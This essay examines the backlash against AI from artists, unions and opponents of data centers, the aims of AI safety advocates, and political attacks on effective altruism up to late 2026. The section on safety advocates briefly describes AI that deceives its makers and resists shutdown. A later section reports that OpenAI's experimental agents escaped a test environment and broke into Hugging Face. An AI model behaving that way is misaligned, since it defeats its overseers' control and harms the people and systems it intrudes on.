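# Does Allying with Artists and Workers against AI Harm the Reputation of AI Safety Advocates?

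## Who is in the backlash against AI, and how do its aims differ from those of AI safety?

Two groups of people campaign against the way technology companies build artificial intelligence (AI), and until about 2023 they had little to do with each other. Artists, performers, writers and other workers object to AI's effect on their livelihoods, and their boycotts, strikes, lawsuits and calls for bans make up the backlash against AI. AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even one in which humans lose control of it. Some people in both groups now want an alliance, but some safety advocates fear it would damage their reputation as serious people who don't oppose technology in general. How reasonable that fear is depends partly on what each group wants, and their demands have less in common than the phrase "anti-AI" suggests.

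### From ArtStation to Comic-Con

The artists' quarrel with AI companies intensified in 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion reached the public. These programs turn a typed description into a picture in seconds. Developers train them on enormous numbers of captioned pictures, many copied from the web, until the programs can produce new pictures to match new captions. For the most part, the developers neither asked nor paid the people who made the originals.

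Artists in games and film use ArtStation, a site owned by Epic Games, to host their portfolios and look for work. In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began appearing on its homepage, and users protested by posting the same image, a crossed-out "AI", to their own portfolios. PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art* credits the image to an artist named Alexander Nanitchkov. PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) reported that thousands of copies had filled the site's trending page by December 14.

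ArtStation's managers handled the protest badly. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that moderators took the protest images down and users put up more, some with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening". By December 16 ArtStation had introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could use to declare their work off limits to AI developers. Artists had to tag each picture themselves, and anything untagged stayed available. ArtStation said it did not want to be a gatekeeper whose rules "stifle" AI research and commercialization. PC Gamer counted 14,600 likes on one hostile reply, and some users deleted their accounts.

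People still argue about whether AI training on artists' work should be opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in rule lets a developer train on a work only after its maker agrees, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it until the maker objects. Most artists will never get around to objecting, and many will never learn that they can, so the default determines what happens to most of the art.

Then, in January 2023, the concept artist Karla Ortiz and two others sued the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, along with the art site DeviantArt. Boycotts followed, if the term includes refusing to buy, show or host AI-made work. In August 2023 fans of the game Dungeons & Dragons noticed an odd-looking giant in an illustration and asked online whether a human had drawn it. The franchise then said it would bar its artists from using AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2024 thousands of artists,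 among them Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and Thom Yorke of Radiohead, signed a petition calling unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat" to their livelihoods, according to Fortune (2024).

Bans spread further in January 2026. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, stopped accepting music made wholly or in substantial part by AI (MusicRadar, *Bandcamp has banned AI music*). San Diego Comic-Con had for some years allowed AI images in its art show if they were labeled and not for sale. After artists, including Ortiz, complained publicly, the organizers banned AI images completely within 24 hours, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. Other conventions, including Dragon Con and Emerald City Comic Con, had already acted (Animation Magazine, *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show*, 2026).

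All of these targets depend on the goodwill of artists or fans, which helps explain why they gave in so quickly. None of them builds AI. Ortiz was relieved about Comic-Con but told 404 Media that generative AI would still "creep its nasty way" in somehow.

### What the strikes won

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 were the first large labor dispute in which AI was a central issue. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, was on strike for 148 days, until late September. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the union's main demands on AI were bans on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI text as source material, and training AI on members' scripts.

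The writers won their first two demands. The one about source material matters because a writer who adapts an existing work can end up with a lesser credit and fewer rights than one who invents a story. A studio could have had a chatbot produce a rough draft and then hired a human to "adapt" it. The union's basic contract (the MBA) now rules that out, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and cannot make them use AI tools. On training, the union won only an acknowledgment that it might still argue that the contract or other law forbids training AI on scripts. Good Morning America pointed out at the time that the deal did not stop studios from doing so.

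The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck in July 2023 and suspended the strike on November 9. The studios, by the Authors Guild's account, had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse the scans for any purpose. The contract that members ratified in December instead turns on consent. Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV Theatrical Contract* (2023) sets out how it works:

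- A digital replica is a copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. Producers need the performer's explicit signed consent to make one on the job, and generally need consent again to use it in scenes the performer never played.
- A synthetic performer is an invented person who looks real but resembles nobody in particular. Here there is no one to give consent, so producers have to notify the union and bargain with it before putting a synthetic performer in a human role.

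Consent rules give actors limited protection because producers decide whom to hire. SAG-AFTRA conceded in its member bulletin *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may turn away an actor who refuses to be scanned.

Both unions renewed their contracts in spring 2026, this time for four years and without a strike. The writers kept their 2023 terms. Studios must now also give the WGA written notice if they license scripts for training commercial AI systems, and the union can then ask to discuss the license, including pay for writers. The actors had hoped for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, which would have required anyone using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources called this a nonstarter in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The studios agreed to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it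 brings "significant additional value". The contract doesn't define that phrase, so arbitrators may have to interpret it. More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of about 19%, according to the Associated Press report in WGAU's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

These contracts govern how an employer may use AI in ways that affect its own workers, which is about all a union contract can cover. None of them restricts what an AI company may build.

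### The backlash in late 2026

Artists' incomes are still under pressure. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports on a survey, published in November 2026 by Britain's Association of Illustrators, in which almost half of illustrators had lost work to generative AI. The true share may be lower, because illustrators who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey. Later that month CNN talked to more than a dozen artists about Facebook and Instagram, where AI-made pictures are crowding out their own and Meta, which owns both sites, was proposing new terms of service. Some artists were posting less or trying other sites, and some had considered leaving, so the headline under which BNN Bloomberg carried the story, *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), overstates it.

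Most of the big campaigns want a share of the AI business rather than its shutdown. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026, and PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026) counted hundreds of public figures behind it. In its launch statement, printed in Allegro's *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), the campaign asks for paid licenses and a right to opt out of training, and warns that unlicensed copying threatens "America's AI superiority", which it wants to preserve.

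The American Federation of Musicians, the musicians' union in the United States and Canada, belongs to that coalition and also runs its own campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*. The union wants consent, credit and compensation, and the campaign's organizers write that they are "not here to fight technology". The union is suing record companies that licensed their catalogs to the AI music services Suno and Udio and, the union says, failed to pay the musicians who played on the records.

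Other workers have taken up the issue alongside older concerns. Journalists and other staff in the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for AI protections, as well as for health care, hybrid work and higher wages. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, wants unions to organize well beyond both the workplace and what labor law covers.

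Most calls for outright bans come from a different group, the opponents of data centers, where companies train and run AI. New York passed a statewide moratorium in June 2026. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) described a movement winning in both Democratic and Republican areas. After the November midterm elections, Huq's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* interpreted the results as a broad, bipartisan reaction against data centers. In December, organizers announced an international day of action in Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* (2026), citing climate emissions, mass surveillance and military uses of AI. Many of these opponents are neither artists nor threatened workers, but politicians and newspaper readers are likely to see all these groups as one revolt, and anyone who allies with part of it may become associated with the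 rest.

### AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates most fear existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They argue that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, with no reliable way to check what goals those systems learn. Developers train such a system by rewarding behavior that looks right, rather than writing its goals in directly. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability could deceive its makers, resist being switched off and gather resources, and people might not get a chance to correct the mistake. Many advocates also worry about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Advocates disagree widely about the odds of disaster. Some think it is close to certain if companies carry on as they are, while others put the chance at a few percent and consider that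 far too high.

Nearly all AI safety advocates want evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things or misbehaves when there is no sign that it is being watched. They also want companies to report serious incidents, as airlines do. Some want licensing, which would require companies to get a government permit to train or release the most capable systems. Others want a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

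Before 2023, hardly any AI safety advocates campaigned in public. They wrote papers, advised officials and talked to researchers inside the companies. The field was tiny and its central claim sounded like science fiction, so the support of a few respected experts seemed more useful than a large public following. Publicity might also have backfired by convincing governments and investors to race to build powerful AI. Climate change had shown what can happen when an issue splits along party lines. And many advocates had friends at the AI companies, or worked there, and hoped to persuade them from within. In May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. An illustrator who believes those companies stole artists' work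 could reasonably have wondered whether safety advocates sided with the companies.

In December 2022, the same month as the ArtStation protest, AI risk researcher Katja Grace challenged the quiet approach in an essay called *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. Grace observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone had given very little thought to asking anyone to build it more slowly. Since then, groups such as PauseAI have held street protests, though many advocates still prefer the quiet approach.

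### The demands side by side

The table gives typical positions. Individuals in both groups depart from them.

| Demand | Artists and workers | AI safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for training data, ideally opt-in | Central | Mostly indifferent |
| Pay for the use of work or likeness | Central | Mostly indifferent |
| Labels on AI-made material | Common | Some support, to limit deception |
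| Contract limits on replacing people | Central for unions | Mostly indifferent; some opposed |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Rare | Central |
| Reports of serious incidents | Rare | Central |
| Limits or a pause on the most capable systems | Some support, often as part of a wider "no" to AI | Central for some, too strong for others |

Much of the divide between artists and AI safety advocates is indifference, because the two groups worry about different systems. An image generator that could never threaten humanity can eliminate an illustrator's commissions, and a lab could pay every artist in its training data and still produce a system it cannot control. Safety advocates usually propose rules only for the few most capable models, which would leave most of the tools that artists complain about unregulated.

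Artists and AI safety advocates sometimes use the same words for different demands, which hides some of the difference between their aims. A musician who asks for licensing wants developers to get permission from the copyright holder and pay a fee, while a safety advocate wants them to need a permit from the state. Similarly, "transparency" can mean disclosing whose pictures went into a model, as an artist might want, or disclosing the results of its safety tests, as a safety advocate might.

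The two groups also share some aims. Both think that AI companies should not set their own rules, and both want them to disclose more. Both dislike AI that impersonates real people. A moratorium on data centers may please someone who worries about an electricity bill and someone who worries about extinction, although the second person gains little if the company builds elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) connects the two groups' concerns. It argues that humans could lose control without any dramatic takeover, because economies, cultures and states treat people decently partly because they need people's labor and participation. That need fades if AI replaces people in one role after another. On this view, which not all safety advocates accept, an illustrator's lost commissions are a small, early part of the problem that safety advocates worry about.

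Some of these aims conflict outright. "Stealing Isn't Innovation" appeals to American superiority in AI, while many safety advocates think the race for superiority is the main danger. Licensing fees would give artists an income that grows with the industry. Many safety advocates also look forward to a future in which trustworthy AI does most of the work, which is not what striking actors want. How far safety advocates should support artists on copyright is a separate dispute.

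### The Luddites

Critics call both groups Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers. In March 1811, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops and smashing knitting frames with hammers. They signed their threatening letters with the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had once wrecked a frame in a rage. Their trade had already used knitting frames for two centuries. The knitters objected to employers who cut rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings cut from a single sheet of cloth. They often spared the frames of masters who paid the accepted price. They also tried politics, and in 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

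The movement spread north, where workers objected more to the machines themselves. Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woolen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames that could do the job without them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked steam-powered looms. The government sent in thousands of soldiers, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men. The last big raid, on a lace factory in Loughborough, came in 1816.

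Since the Luddites lost, and the textile industry went on to make Britain rich, later generations remembered them as opponents of progress. By the twentieth century, "Luddite" meant anyone who feared or misunderstood machines. In a well-known 1959 lecture, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". Historians were already taking another view. Eric Hobsbawm had argued in 1952 that machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way to put pressure on employers when unions were illegal.

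Some writers have since adopted the name Luddite. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990, and "neo-Luddite" came to mean someone who opposes a technology for its effect on work and ways of life. Brian Merchant's history *Blood in the Machine*, published in September 2023, the month the writers' strike ended, connects the frame-breakers to gig workers and artists facing AI. Merchant sees the Luddites' fight as one over who owns the machines and who gets the money they make. That fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well but the Yorkshire croppers less well, since many croppers wanted the shearing frames gone altogether.

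Like the Luddite knitters, the Hollywood unions accept new machines on terms that protect their members. The demand of safety advocates who want a pause sounds closer to the popular caricature of Luddites, because they want a certain kind of machine not to exist, at least for now. Most of them would reject the comparison, because they welcome nearly every other technology and much of AI. Grace anticipated the charge in the 2022 essay and answered that choosing between technologies is not Luddism.

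## Do critics already call AI safety advocates anti-technology?

Critics were calling AI safety advocates Luddites seven years before the ArtStation protest. These attacks began before the alliance with artists and workers existed, so the alliance cannot have started them. The attacks have since become more frequent and far more political, and by September 2026 the president of the United States was making them. Critics rarely mention artists or unions in these attacks.

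### The Luddite Award

In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced that "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse had won its annual Luddite Award for what it considered the year's worst anti-technology ideas (ITIF, 2016). They received 27% of a public vote on ten nominees, which ITIF had named in December. ITIF (2015) defined neo-Luddites loosely, as a growing array of economic and ideological interests opposed to innovation. Some nominees had money at stake, such as the paper companies that opposed electronic labels.

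Gizmodo traced the nomination to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organized earlier in 2015. The letter, whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, asked for more research on making AI safe and beneficial but did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite and that hardly anyone had invested more than Musk in advancing AI. But he complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society by demonizing the technology. This was already guilt by association, even though Hawking and Musk hadn't allied with any machine-breakers. Atkinson also warned that doomsday talk would erode support for AI research and development. That warning now looks wrong, since investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade.

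### Andreessen's enemies

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies, took a harsher line in 2023. That June, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against the "thought police" who supposedly wanted to hold AI back (Gordon, 2023). He called the AI risk movement a cult and wrote that some of its experts were paid to be "doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. He also argued that the greatest danger was China getting ahead. He rebutted fears of unemployment separately.

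The better-known "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on October 16, 2023. In it, Andreessen described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and listed the names under which it had supposedly operated. "Existential risk" was first on the list, followed by others including sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, and "de-growth". 404 Media highlighted the claim that impeding AI is "a form of murder".

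Andreessen published the manifesto less than three weeks after the Hollywood writers ended their strike. He scoffed at the idea that technology takes jobs, but did not accuse safety advocates of siding with the writers. Two weeks later, his firm told the US Copyright Office that holding AI developers liable for training on copyrighted work would kill or badly hamper the technology. The firm therefore opposed artists and safety advocates in the same month, with different arguments, and apparently saw no need to connect them.

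### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November 2025, the critics included David Sacks, another venture capitalist, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. Roytburg reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

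Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud. She concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots.

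EA donors do pay for much of AI safety, but it is harder to establish what their money paid for. The billion dollars covers efforts to study the risk as well as publicize it, and Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, has funded technical research at AI companies. Hundreds of groups share donors and a vocabulary, but they may or may not coordinate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

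As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited the fact that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the source of those figures, Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, also reported 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. It would be odd if a campaign aimed at the American debate had left the Dutch slightly less optimistic than Americans. Adelstein also pointed out that most people's fears about AI were of cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the fears these donors pay to spread.

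Safety advocates who are wary of allying with artists expect the association to hurt their own reputation. Sacks instead used association with safety advocates to make other people's discontent look bought. On this account, someone who resented losing work to AI would be repeating billionaires' propaganda. Critics have made a similar accusation against Humans First, a conservative anti-AI group spun out of the Center for AI Safety. They have called it astroturf, meaning a campaign that poses as grassroots while a hidden sponsor organizes and pays for it.

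### The campaign of September 2026

The largest attack so far was a response to warnings from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a researcher quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

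Trump answered on Monday, September 14, with a burst of posts on Truth Social. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), one of them began, "I am the Hoax Buster," and Trump went on to mock the idea of robots marching into cities. He compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, according to Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026).

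Other officials criticized EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, wrote that the administration argues China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described official memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

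The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser portrayed EA as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that put "shrimp over families", a dig at its interest in animal welfare. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried, and called the family and professional ties between EA and Anthropic's founders "the Anthropic knot". Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, identifies as an effective altruist.

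Writers outside the government focused on money. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, had some factual basis, since FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, tried to show that EA had planned the push for a slowdown. Part of the evidence was about a July 28 open letter in which 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits had helped organize the letter, and Wang found that a leader of one had held an EA Forum account since 2015, spoken at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for a grantmaker that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. These facts show that the organizers moved in EA circles, but they don't explain why 1,300 employees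 asked the government to restrain their own industry.

Critics on the left have nearly the opposite complaint, that safety advocates are not anti-technology enough. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, treats EA as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's rich adopted to justify hoarding wealth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. An illustrator who has just watched Anthropic's chief executive become the public face of AI safety is also more likely to complain that safety advocates are too close to the industry than that they are anti-technology.

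### What the charges are

The table sorts eight prominent attacks by content: ITIF's award, Andreessen's essay and manifesto, Sacks's charge, the memo, and the September statements by Trump, the Defense Department and Michael. Several appear more than once.

| Charge | Who made it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy of progress | ITIF (2016); Andreessen's manifesto (2023) | Alarm frightens off support for AI, and delay costs lives |
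| Doomsday cult | Andreessen's essay (2023); Michael and the memo (2026) | Belief in an AI catastrophe, along with other unusual beliefs |
| Tool of rich donors | Andreessen's essay (2023); Sacks (2025); the memo (2026) | Grants from a small circle of EA donors |
| Help to China | Andreessen's essay (2023); Sacks (2025); the Defense Department (2026) | A slower United States would lose its lead |
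| Front for the left | Trump and the memo (2026) | Likeness to climate warnings and the "Russiagate" inquiry; EA's social views |

According to published accounts, the critics did not mention a tie to artists or unions in any of the eight attacks. Journalists have quoted only parts of the memo and of Trump's posts, so a passing reference is possible, but it was plainly not the main charge. Eight famous attacks are not a random sample, and it is easy to find people on social media who lump safety advocates together with angry illustrators. Still, these critics have the most influence, and they had every reason to use whatever would embarrass their targets.

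They could easily have found such ties. *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a spring 2026 New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald, describes Jack Gardner, a rock bassist in Boise who was upset that AI developers had used copyrighted music. He and his wife Cathryn started a local branch of PauseAI, which gets some funding from effective altruists. Cathryn Gardner said that Boise's artists had been "really passionate about it".

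The plain accusation of being against technology is the oldest of the five, but it wasn't the main theme in 2026, perhaps because it fits the current targets poorly. Amodei runs one of the world's leading AI companies, and Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It is easier to call such people strange, rich or disloyal, and critics can draw on EA's demographics to do so. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which EA members were 70% left-leaning, 75% white and on average 32 years old.

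Critics of artists and workers use other arguments. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2024 that some creative jobs that AI eliminates perhaps shouldn't have existed in the first place. Trump said in July 2025 that an AI program could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book, and added that China wasn't paying. Critics can therefore use the China argument against either artists or safety advocates without mentioning the other group.

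Opponents of data centers are more likely to be called NIMBYs, people who object to building anything near their own homes. But some are now also called doomers, a derogatory label usually applied to AI safety advocates. According to the Miami Herald, the industry has blamed the whole backlash on doomers and NIMBYs, and Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, had recently been called a doomer. "I've been called a lot of things," Bahr said, "but doomers is a new one."

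### Did the campaign work?

The best-known poll of public opinion that week was conducted for Politico by the research company Public First, which questioned 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

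| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Even among Trump voters, most did not regard the danger from AI as a hoax, and slightly more wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. About half of people overall thought that AI leaders meant their warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

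Forlini cited the 63% figure as a sign that anti-AI sentiment had grown since the administration began its campaign, but the poll can't show whether it had. Interviewing began the day before Trump's posts and ended when the campaign had barely begun, before the memo and much of the press coverage. Some respondents therefore answered before the campaign started, and many others had probably not heard of it. As a single poll, it also has no earlier result to compare with.

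A second poll showing a rise in fear of AI would not tell us whether the attacks on EA had an effect either. In the same few days, Americans also heard about the researcher's resignation, Amodei's essay, and Altman and Musk's support for it, any of which could have raised fear of AI while the attacks lowered it. Public First asked people about AI, and the attacks could damage effective altruists without making anyone less afraid of AI. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to show the attacks to a random half of a group and compare their answers with the other half's.

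Later figures have the same weakness. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but Trump was unpopular in general. Jamil (2026) posted the philosopher Peter Singer's reply to the campaign as *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. In it, Singer cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's ideas support the movement, but people who have learned about EA probably liked it more to begin with.

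The intended audience may have included officials as well as the public. The memo's author had Trump in mind as a reader, and Forlini thinks opponents of regulation want to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. A reputation for strangeness can do harm among officials. Months before the campaign, White House staff advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Anthropic had been distancing itself from EA since at least 2025, when Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't identify with the term. Some of that reputational damage goes back to Bankman-Fried's fraud, and none of it depended on allying with artists.

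### Where the critics have a point

Some AI safety advocates do want to stop a technology. PauseAI seeks to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and the Future of Life Institute has gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence. Critics can fairly report those demands, but they are wrong to attribute them to the whole movement, much of which wants tests and incident reports, or to infer a dislike of technology in general. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that technology had "drastically improved human well-being" and that this was why much of its work focused on scientific progress.

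Critics and voters may also reasonably want to know that a billionaire is funding a local campaign against AI, and who is funding the other side. The Miami Herald reports that the AI industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees aimed at politicians who question AI. The source of the money doesn't show whether either side's argument is sound.

Andreessen's best argument is that delaying AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. Road crashes alone kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, 600,000 real people would die for each year of delay, even though nobody could name them in advance.

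Safety advocates can reply that a pause on the most capable general systems need not delay driving software or most medical AI. Even if it did, the comparison depends on how much the delay improves safety. Suppose advanced AI would end all human death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to about 60 million deaths, roughly the number of people who die each year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than that, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

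Advocates who think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that another year of research could cut that risk by a tenth, would therefore accept the delay even on those terms. Critics such as Sacks believe that China would carry on regardless. If they are right, people would die waiting for treatments during an American pause that might not reduce the danger at all, so many advocates want an international agreement, an idea that Trump rejected in September.

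## How could an ally's image harm AI safety advocates?

Prominent critics have attacked AI safety advocates for a decade without mentioning artists or unions. That could change if the advocates openly allied with them, and an unpopular ally might put people off even if no critic pointed it out. Psychologists have studied how the public judges feminists, climate campaigners and animal rights activists, and whether one group's image affects another's through guilt by association. They have barely begun to study opponents of AI, so most of the evidence comes from other movements.

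### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives the most detailed version of the worry in his essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He expected a popular movement to do more harm than good. The essay came out in early September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. PauseAI was growing at the time, and some safety advocates had decided that politicians would act only if voters pushed them.

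Although artists are not his main subject, he thinks organizers can't build a mass movement out of technical arguments about losing control of AI, which have had plenty of publicity without catching on as a political platform. They would have to draw on existing anger about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology in general. A popular AI safety movement would therefore have to include much of the backlash against AI, even without a formal alliance.

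Leicht expects the damage to reputation to happen like this:

1. Few people know the field. Only a small expert audience has followed the arguments for AI safety, so its most visible members define it for everyone else. Leicht points out that Bankman-Fried's downfall hurt AI safety badly, although the media covered it less than they tend to cover protests.
2. Opponents look for material. Popular campaigns involve awkward allies, extreme positions and careless statements, and critics can pin any of these on safety advocates in general.
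3. Safety groups can't easily claim to be separate from the protesters, because the same donors are likely to fund both.
4. Experts lose credibility. Officials who connect a policy researcher with "perceived crackpot protesters" take the research less seriously.
5. Real public support starts to look manufactured, because officials learn that somebody paid to organize part of it.

Leicht argues for most of this without demonstrating it, though later events have supported some of it. Critics do search widely for material, and the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 even mentioned shrimp. Weiss-Blatt's map of the field also shows shared funding, but that funding connects safety groups with each other and with protest groups such as PauseAI. Unions get most of their money from members' dues, so a critic could not trace the Writers Guild's budget to the same donors. If those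 donors began funding artists' campaigns, the connection might harm the artists more than it harmed the safety advocates.

Leicht's main evidence that authentic support matters is the July 2025 vote in which 99 senators removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He credits popular opposition, voiced by the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because nobody could dismiss it as a paid campaign. PauseAI had also opposed the moratorium, but its contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. Leicht thinks a politician cares less about winning an anti-AI group's 5,000 votes than about how many other people share its view, which 5,000 recruits don't reliably show.

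Two months after the essay appeared, Sacks made almost exactly the accusation that Leicht had predicted. Such critics can now also point to ControlAI, a British nonprofit that pays popular video creators to cover AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Sponsorship isn't astroturfing if viewers know who paid, but a critic could still cite the ratio of roughly 200 to one as evidence of it. Nobody has shown that lawmakers discounted genuine opposition to AI because of such accusations.

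The claim about experts has the least support. White House staff considered Amodei "too weird" to meet Trump, but they were judging Amodei himself, not any protesters. Leicht's premise that few people know the field has also become less plausible since the president began attacking AI safety in September 2026. A boycott of AI art would now have to attract enormous attention to change how the public sees the field.

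Leicht's other objections start from policy. Experts keep changing their minds about which AI rules would help. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025, and its members might have treated any change of demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still measure their progress by the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects a movement with no such measure to drift toward causes that attract support more easily, such as hostility to corporations or to technology. The movement would then gradually take on its allies' image. He would prefer groups that each campaign on a single issue, such as artists' copyright, partly because the public wouldn't identify them with AI safety.

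Supporters of a popular movement reply that a good reputation among experts is of limited use. PauseAI's organizers recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. That is only one politician's remark, but Leicht's approach does have this weakness, because officials can easily ignore experts who have no voters behind them.

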